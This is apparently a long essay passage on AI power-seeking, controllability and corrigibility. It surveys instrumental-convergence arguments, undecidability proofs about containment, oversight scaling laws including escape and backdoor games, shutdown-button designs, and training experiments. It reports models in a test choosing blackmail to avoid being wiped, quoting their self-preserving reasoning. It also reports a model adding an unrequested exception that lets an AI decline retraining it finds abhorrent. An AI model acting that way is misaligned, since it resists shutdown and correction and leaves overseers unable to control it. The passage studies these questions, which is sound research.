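The counting argument is harder to apply to real systems, because training selects some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered all the goals that would have produced the behaviour rewarded in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of these at random. Such a goal could give any value to situations the agent never met in training. If the agent later faces a new choice between shutting down and continuing, the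 counting argument applies again to the unfamiliar outcomes, and the agent will probably avoid shutdown. The argument would not apply in the same way to an agent whose training had included many shutdown choices.

Turner later rejected the premise behind such results, including his own. He argued that reward is a signal that strengthens some of a network's computations during training, and that the network need not come to represent reward or try to maximise it. He said he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work, though he remained proud of the original paper within its scope.

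Turner's evidence included a small network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Countless other goals fit the training equally well, such as reaching the bottom left square in every new maze. Someone who assumed that training picks among these goals at random would have thought the network's actual behaviour very unlikely. Turner had predicted it by asking which features of the maze had regularly accompanied reward.

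The maze result is evidence against the assumption of a random goal, but it weakens Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion less, because an agent that is still running can more easily reach either the cheese or the corner. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe more specifically how training could lead to power-seeking. They argue that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn unintended goals, carry them into new situations, and seek power to achieve them. Experiments have to settle this, because it is a claim about what training tends to produce.

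Current agents also get goals from their prompts, which the theorems do not cover. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, got its goal of making a profit from its written instructions. If a model plans competently towards such a goal, the first step of Bostrom's argument holds for as long as the task lasts, regardless of what training put into the weights.

### Gallow's objection

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, the most detailed philosophical criticism of this view, accepts that an AI system may have goals and plan well. Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that resources would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, yet few try to become one, because trying takes time and will probably fail.

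To test the claim that capable systems will pursue resources and independence, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that no outcome has a higher expected value for her than any other, and that how much she values one outcome is independent of how much she values the rest. He proves that in any single decision between two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. If Sia is calculating digits of pi and could pause to seize more machines, we can't assume that she would mind the pause less than calculating more slowly.

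Gallow finds three biases. With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one whose result is more certain. In one example, her chances of choosing the three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent instead of a third each. In many decisions, she is also more likely than not to keep her present desires. In a series of decisions, she leans towards options that leave her more choices later, which is close to what the power-seeking theorem shows.

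Gallow denies that this last bias amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. With at most five rounds, she has six possible plans, and only one of them begins with the safe option. If her desires are random, she will probably pull the trigger. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. He also stresses that "more likely" does not mean "likely". For example, people asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either.

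However, random desires are a poor model of the systems that companies build, a problem Gallow explicitly sets aside. Operators want profits, working software and scientific results, and money and computing power help with all of these. As an agent with such goals becomes more capable, more of what is useful to it becomes worth pursuing. Gallow objects that the drawbacks of pursuing something depend on an agent's desires, so greater intelligence need not reduce them. That holds for Sia, but for an agent told to make a profit, opening another server account takes money and tokens, and a more capable agent may well need less of both. Realistic goals can also weaken the argument, because training may produce an agent that wants to do its task in the way its operator intended.

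Gallow's mathematics also gives some cause for concern. He proves that when Sia has n options, the chance that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2^(n−1). If seizing machines were one of three options, the chance that she chose it would be at least 25 per cent. This minimum halves with each added option.

### Recent replies and further objections

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He observes that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. For example, whether an agent with a million dollars and no network access is more powerful than one with access and no money depends on what each is trying to do. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. This matches Bostrom's focus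 on a superintelligence without rivals, and it means the thesis predicts least about agents like those in use now.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the instrumental convergence thesis strong enough to support fears of an existential catastrophe. The version he disputes is stronger than the claim that capable systems will seek independence. For example, an agent that rented a spare server to protect its work from an unreliable operator would support a modest form of Bostrom's thesis without threatening humanity's survival.

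Philosophers disagree most directly about goal preservation. Gallow considers it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, whereas Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require it, because an agent that drops a goal does not neglect the means to any goal it still has. They may be right about what rationality requires, but capable systems could still tend to preserve their goals. A planner deciding whether to permit a change to its goal will compare the two futures by its present goal, and the future in which it keeps that goal will usually score higher.

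In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that neither of two leading accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal supports the dangerous version of the thesis. On one account, a step promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but whether it does so depends on the alternative it is compared with. Having its own server improves an agent's prospects compared with having no server, but perhaps not compared with staying on the server its operator already maintains.

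*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, raises the more practical objection that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. A chess program searches positions on a board, and no sequence of moves includes the power switch. The objection is strong if Omohundro's robot is an ordinary chess program, but weaker for an agent built on a language model, which can read an email about its own shutdown and write a request for another server.

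### What the argument predicts

If instrumental reasoning drives an agent's behaviour, the agent should resist shutdown and seek resources more often when doing so would help it finish its task. Researchers could give an agent the same task twice, scheduling its shutdown before the work is finished in one version and afterwards in the other. The agent should resist more often when shutdown would interrupt the work. It should resist less often when it learns that another copy will complete the task, and it should try less often to get extra money or computing power when the operator has already supplied enough.

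If this view is right, systems with unrelated goals should all tend to seek resources and independence, and do so more often in long, open-ended tasks than in short ones. The tendency should also be stronger in models that plan better, unless their developers have trained them to accept shutdown.

A language model might resist shutdown because the scene resembles one of the many stories in its training text about machines resisting their makers. If it is imitating those stories, its behaviour should follow the wording of the scene, even when shutdown makes no difference to the task. The strongest evidence against the argument would be a capable agent, with a long task and no special training against taking resources, that repeatedly passed up easy and safe chances to secure what the task needed. Such an agent would lack the tendency that Omohundro expected in systems of any design.

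## The view that control must fail as capability grows

Whether people could restrain a capable system that sought independence depends on its controllability, the degree to which they can direct, correct or stop it, whatever it is trying to do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that controllability falls as capability rises, and that people cannot keep full control of a system much more intelligent than they are. His argument does not rely on instrumental goals, so it would also apply to a system that sought nothing for itself but was too complicated for anyone to supervise.

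### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy argues for this view in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and in a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but he focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that would also work for easier systems.

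His main example is a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good.

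Yampolskiy criticises all four types of control. An explicitly controlled machine carries out careless and malicious orders as readily as sensible ones. It also cannot follow every order, because obeying "Disobey!" would require disobeying it. Implicit and aligned control leave some decisions to the car, so safety depends on how well it assesses danger and infers the passenger's intentions. People's wishes are also inconsistent and change over time. Delegated control might be the safest if the machine were wise and kind, but the passenger would no longer be in control.

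The example shows that no machine can be both perfectly obedient and perfectly safe. No taxi driver can be both either, but passengers can accept a driver who stops at the next safe place and listens when they object. To show that control must fail, Yampolskiy needs to explain why such compromises would stop working as the machine became more capable.

He offers several arguments. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, so some larger minds must be beyond any person's full understanding. He also treats capability and control as a trade-off, citing Wiener's remark about intelligent slaves. His most direct argument is that whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as it is. People would then need a controlled superintelligence before they could build one, and something still more capable to control that.

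Some forms of control need no such intelligence. The staff who ran Claudius could have revoked its keys without understanding its business plan, and the same step would work on a smarter agent that had no other source of access. The regress is more convincing when control depends on judging the system's work, as it did for the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is of a kind known to be unsolvable before investing in a solution. Nobody has published a proof that people can control a superintelligence. He concludes that those who say such control is possible bear the burden of proof, and that they have so far offered only opinions.

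The same paper quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is himself pessimistic. He argues that a claim of impossibility is very strong and needs its own proof, because it covers every design that anyone will ever think of and a single working design would refute it.

Yampolskiy's position is reasonable as advice to a company about to build a superintelligence, because the company would be imposing the risk on everyone else. But the lack of proof that control is possible is weak evidence that it will fail. People keep many machines under control without proof that they will always succeed. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety is not enough because there is no second chance with an existential risk, and that several mathematical impossibility results support his conclusion.

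### The halting problem and the harm problem

The best-known of these results builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. The problem is to find a procedure that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year might finish tomorrow.

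Turing showed that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, predicts whether that program would finish when given its own text, and does the opposite. If the prediction is "finishes", the contrary program loops forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts it will do, so the prediction is wrong.

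Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended this to harm. They assumed, generously, that programmers could define harm to humans precisely. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always determines correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a short program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
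3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm causes harm if T finishes and causes none if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T finishes on I.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Predicting its behaviour would then mean predicting arbitrary programs. They conclude that no algorithm can always block such a machine when it would do harm and let it act when it would not. They accept that approximate methods may still work, with an error rate that could be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

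The proof does not show that control gets harder as capability grows. HaltHarm is a few lines long and has no intelligence, and the same theorem applies to phone apps, which people use every day without a guarantee that they are harmless. The theorem is also only about prediction. An operator who cannot tell in advance whether a program will do harm may still be able to switch it off when it starts to, although, as Wiener warned, a machine may act too fast to be interrupted.

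### Proofs about particular programs

The main reply came within weeks from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns a procedure that must work for all programs, while engineers need to know about the one they are building. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have verified far more complicated software, including an operating system.

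Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They argued that formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets a specification, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as train schedulers, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. CSER answered that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle.

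Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, turn the reply into a design principle. They agree that nobody can test an arbitrary existing model for alignment, but argue that developers could build a system from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned and guarantee that it always halts. Developers would first have to prove that the operations are aligned, and nobody has a comparable proof for the weights of a large language model.

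Yampolskiy answers that a proof about a program covers only the version somebody checked. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks one of his later interviews into premises. One is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code in its surroundings, where no guarantee about the original would apply. Agents already do something similar on a small scale. Claudius's behaviour depended on its notes and on web pages as well as its weights, so a proof about the weights alone would not have covered much of that behaviour.

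In the same interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would be like writing the most complex software ever made without any bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. This is a good argument against a permanent guarantee, but control could last a long time without one.

### What it would cost to refuse everything unproved

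An operator could avoid the undecidability problem by running only programs proved safe. If the proofs are sound and the definition of harm is right, this would exclude every harmful program, but also some safe ones.

Pérez-Acle (2026) worked out part of this loss in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. He imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, whose rule is that no program may ever "open the safe". One program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so the gatekeeper has to refuse the program.

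No improvement to the rulebook would remove every such case. For any sound rulebook, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if and only if it finds one. Such a certificate would be false, because finding it would make the program open the safe. A sound rulebook allows no false certificates, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe, but the rulebook cannot certify it. Pérez-Acle proved that a rulebook n bits long always fails to certify some safe program of about n bits.

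A time limit makes every case decidable. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in an isolated test environment for an hour and see what it does. No checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Such programs have to be built on purpose, and simulations with 2.2 million random programs showed that they are rare. They also cause few problems if the gatekeeper is allowed to refuse programs, because it can reject them.

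The rule is therefore practical when the forbidden action is precise and the programs are ordinary. It is much less practical when the forbidden outcome is "harm to humans" and the program is a leading AI model, because nobody can state that property exactly, let alone prove it. An operator who applied the rule to whole models would have to refuse every model now in use. Positive duties raise a further difficulty, because no finite record can show that a program will go on answering every customer. By contrast, if a program ever opens the safe, anyone who watches for long enough will see it.

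*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) generalises the trade-off, arguing that no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once, even for finite systems. The refusal rule gives up completeness. Yampolskiy would say it also gives up the benefits, since he holds that restricted intelligence cannot outperform the unrestricted kind. If the most valuable plans are those people cannot check, operators will lose more by refusing them as capability grows, and will be more tempted to drop the rule.

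### Measuring oversight as the gap widens

In practice, operators rely on overseers that are right often enough. Many AI companies hope to use scalable oversight, in which weaker but trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the success of this oversight depends on the difference in capability between the two systems.

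They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model instructed to defeat it, and rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in the game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A model with the same score as its opponent wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model also has a general score, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once better play is impossible, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are.

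They ran four games with up to 14 models. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the stronger system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group by discussion and voting | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
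| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | Helps the flaw's author more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps the overseer but not the AI | 9.4% |

The Debate result is worse than it looks, because a judge picking at random would be right half the time. But in three of the four games, the overseer gained more from general ability than its opponent did, so oversight in those games would become easier if both sides improved together. These results support the claim that oversight fails as the gap between the two sides widens, which is narrower than Yampolskiy's claim that control fails as capability grows.

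People do not improve as fast as AI models, so the capability gap between overseers and the models they oversee will keep growing unless people can trust AI overseers. One proposal is for people to trust one model to supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. This chain is Yampolskiy's hierarchy of controllers, except that each controller may be somewhat weaker than the system it controls. The chain works only if every link works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each link.

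Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Overseeing the final system in a single step then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Two steps of 400 points succeed 25 per cent of the time, and four steps of 200 points succeed 33 per cent of the time. With eight steps, the success rate falls to 27 per cent because there are more steps that can fail. If the overseer has no built-in advantage, a single step is best, but it succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps.

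Those percentages are extrapolations. General scores ranged from 1103 for the weakest model to 1377 for the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond that range and assumed that each step in a chain succeeds or fails independently. The models misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The models all date from April 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the leading ones of December 2026.

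Results reported in 2026 do not show a simple decline in control either. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) compared nine monitor models and detected no link between their capability and how far they fell short of the best possible monitoring, though a sample that small could reveal only a large effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which weaker models could oversee stronger agents when the monitors were arranged well. Sending selected cases to people also raised the detection rate by about 15 per cent compared with blanket oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) concludes that automating AI research could widen or narrow the gap between the oversight it needs and the oversight it gets. Better tools may help people understand the work, but a company may decide not to pay for checking it.

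### Whether a small risk must add up to failure

If a company repeats oversight with every new generation of models, and each generation carries the same chance p of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n generations is (1 − p)^n. Engels and colleagues use this to define a half-life of control, the number of generations after which that chance falls to one half. The half-life is about 6.6 generations when p is 10 per cent and about 69 when p is 1 per cent. With a constant risk, however small, control eventually fails, as Yampolskiy expects.

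The risk need not stay constant. If it started at 10 per cent and halved with each generation, the chance of never losing control would settle at about 81 per cent, even over unlimited generations. The halting problem and the four games don't show whether the risk will fall that fast. That depends partly on developers, who decide how much more capable each model is than the one that oversees it.

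## The view that systems can be built to accept control

An operator does not need to outmatch a capable system that has no reason to resist. People who hold this view often accept that an agent with a fixed goal would protect itself, but they think designers can build a different kind of agent. They have proposed making the agent unsure of its goal, adjusting its rewards, leaving gaps in its preferences, or giving it no goals at all. AI companies mostly rely on training, and some results are now available.

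### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or press the off switch.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot estimates the action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

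- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, if the person judges correctly.

The robot does best by waiting, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

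The advantage disappears if the robot is certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, waiting is worth 10 at most, and less if the person might press the switch by mistake. Human error also reduces the advantage when the robot is unsure. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This equals 4 when e is one third. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch. That is sometimes the right design. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

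However, a robot has less reason to wait as it learns more about what people want. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should wait only if the person errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. A designer could keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

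*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gave the robot information that the person lacks. In that version, even a robot assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because the person can stop a good action without knowing it is good.

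A robot can also be unsure how best to achieve its goal without doubting that the goal is right. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whatever produces it. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

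Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. At a minimum, it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or reports them. It also makes sure that they can still correct it after it has modified itself or built new agents. To study one small part of this, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set five tests for its utility function:

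1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious fix of penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking its shutdown button. They argued that the agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers and would search for methods that the wording of the penalty had missed. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

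Another fix is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward has to be exactly the right size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects 100 points from its normal work, that someone has a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button, and that interfering with the button loses the agent 5 points. If shutting down earns 20 points, leaving the button alone is worth 60 and blocking it is worth 95, so the agent blocks it. If shutting down earns 200, leaving the button alone is worth 150 and getting someone to press it is worth 195, so the agent tries to get it pressed. An agent that could not reach the button might then deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would press it.

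A reward of 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If its normal work becomes worth 150, leaving the button alone is worth 125 and blocking it is worth 145.

Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, adjusts the reward automatically. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility and U_S a utility function that favours shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

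f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The correction adds the value the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Any action therefore has the same expected value whether or not someone presses the button. The agent passes test 1 and will not take a worse action just to change the chance of a press.

However, it fails test 4. Suppose the agent is writing control software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown signal would take slightly longer. The correction already compensates the agent for anything it would lose at shutdown, so the agent will not spend any extra time making the machines obey.

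It also fails tests 2 and 3. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 points after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button after heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it.

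Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might solve the coin problem. They expected the machinery problem to be harder, because tests 4 and 5 conflict. An agent that does its normal job as well as possible until someone presses the button cannot also spend effort on keeping the button working. They knew of no design that passed all five tests.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

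The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the difficulty is not limited to one formula. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his model, in which an agent can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. Thornley makes six assumptions, most of which look harmless. For example, the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It also plans by working backwards from its last decision.

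Under these conditions, the agent acts on its preferences between the outcomes of its choices. It will prevent shutdown if it expects to achieve more by continuing, and cause shutdown if it expects to do better by stopping. Thornley's other theorems suggest that useful agents will usually prefer one or the other, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to control the button. Operators need patient agents for long tasks, because those tasks require sacrifices now for results later.

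Thornley's proposed solution is to drop the assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A person who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will choose either one if it pays a dollar more. But someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music may neither prefer one nor be exactly indifferent, and an extra dollar for the lawyer won't change that.

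He would train agents to have gaps of this kind between futures in which shutdown comes at different times. They would keep ordinary preferences between futures in which it comes at the same time. Suppose an agent expects to shut down on either day 1 or day 2, and can pay one point to make the later date more likely (invented numbers):

| Choice | Points if shutdown comes on day 1 | Points if it comes on day 2 | Chance of reaching day 2 |
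|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 90% |

An agent that maximises expected points blocks the button, because blocking it is worth 18 points and leaving it alone is worth 15. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each shutdown date. Blocking loses a point on either date, so the agent leaves the button alone. It would do the same if reaching day 2 were worth 1,000 points, so the design does not need the constant adjustment that utility indifference needs.

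The main weakness is that the agent rejects blocking only because blocking lowers its scores. If taking over a second server would raise its scores to 11 and 21 and incidentally make it harder to switch off, the agent would take the server. The design removes the incentive to trade a lower score for more running time, but not the incentive to acquire resources that help with the task on any given day.

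Gaps in preferences may also make an agent exploitable. An agent with no preference between A and B might swap A for B, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. It can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Over a long series of decisions, though, that rule could make it behave as if it had the missing preferences, some of which might concern shutdown.

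*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these gaps with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. It adds utilities in which one consideration can outrank another, however much of the other is at stake. A designer could use such a ranking to put shutdown above everything else. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent required to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use vast resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

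### Bengio's AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, would avoid the shutdown problem by not building an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (the means to act on the world). The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that has only intelligence. Such a system would help people understand the world and answer their questions, and it would have no goals that self-preservation could advance.

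Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail around agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high. The proofs that no procedure can detect every harmful program do not rule this out, because the guardrail only makes estimates, which may sometimes be wrong. It could also help with the problem of weak overseers, because a system without goals could be as capable as the agent it checks and would gain nothing by letting the agent escape.

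However, turning such a system into an agent might take little work. Someone could repeatedly ask it what a skilled trader would do next and connect its answers to a brokerage account. Today's agents already work much like this. Companies have a strong reason to build agents, since customers pay for finished work. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on people choosing to keep the system away from tools, or to use it only as a check on agents.

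### What training has achieved

None of these designs describes how developers make current language models accept control. Developers train these models on examples and reward the behaviour they want, rather than writing a utility function, so the practical question is whether what a model learns carries over to situations that its training did not include.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent told to serve American interests learns from company emails that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. Models that chose blackmail often gave an instrumental reason. One wrote that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", meaning its ability to serve its assigned goal.

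The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no examples of agents using tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

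In a first attempt, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well.

In a quite different set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model had no tools and no decision of its own to make. Three million tokens of these conversations brought the rate down to roughly 1 per cent, which had taken about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. Most of the benefit came from having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

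In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward.

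These results count against the idea that a capable model with a long-term goal must resist shutdown. After the advice training, a model in the blackmail scene still noticed that the wipe conflicted with its goal, but it reasoned that it was "being decommissioned through a legitimate company process" and complied. However, the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model harmless, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would withstand tasks that reward cheating. The experiments also used models that are now well behind the leading ones.

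Low scores on the tests could also be misleading. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that the company's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This less encouraging account is compatible with the earlier one, because Kutasov and colleagues had picked out the methods that carried over best, and had also found that the most obvious method did not carry over well. But if training usually changes behaviour only in narrow contexts, good behaviour in a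 shutdown test is weak evidence of how a system will behave during a week-long task with real money and real servers.

Checking why a model accepts control is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model's written reasons for accepting shutdown may reveal less about its actual reasons. His team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

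### Whether a self-modifying system would stay correctable

An AI system that accepts control must also keep accepting it as it improves itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch that the system wants to keep even when it could modify itself. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals could help, since an agent whose goal included staying correctable would try to build correctable successors. But if correctability is only a rule added to some other goal, then by the same argument the agent has a reason to leave the rule out of its successors.

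The proposed designs differ in whether they would keep human control in their successors. A utility-indifferent agent would leave out the shutdown button if that saved a second's work. The robot in the off-switch game would keep the off switch for as long as it expected human judgement to improve the outcome, so its reason for keeping it would weaken as its successors learned more about people. A Scientist AI would have no goal of either changing itself or staying as it is, so the people who built its successor would have to leave out goals again.

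A more ordinary version of the problem arises when a current model helps to train its successor. Developers have to train the successor to accept control all over again, and the current model may write some of the training material.

Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes a failed attempt to train a model to accept correction. Lundqvist used Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model's acceptance of correction seem natural even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let an AI decline to carry out "a change it finds abhorrent with its own hands". The documents did not make the trained model consent to objectionable retraining in any test, although the same technique had worked for other unusual beliefs.

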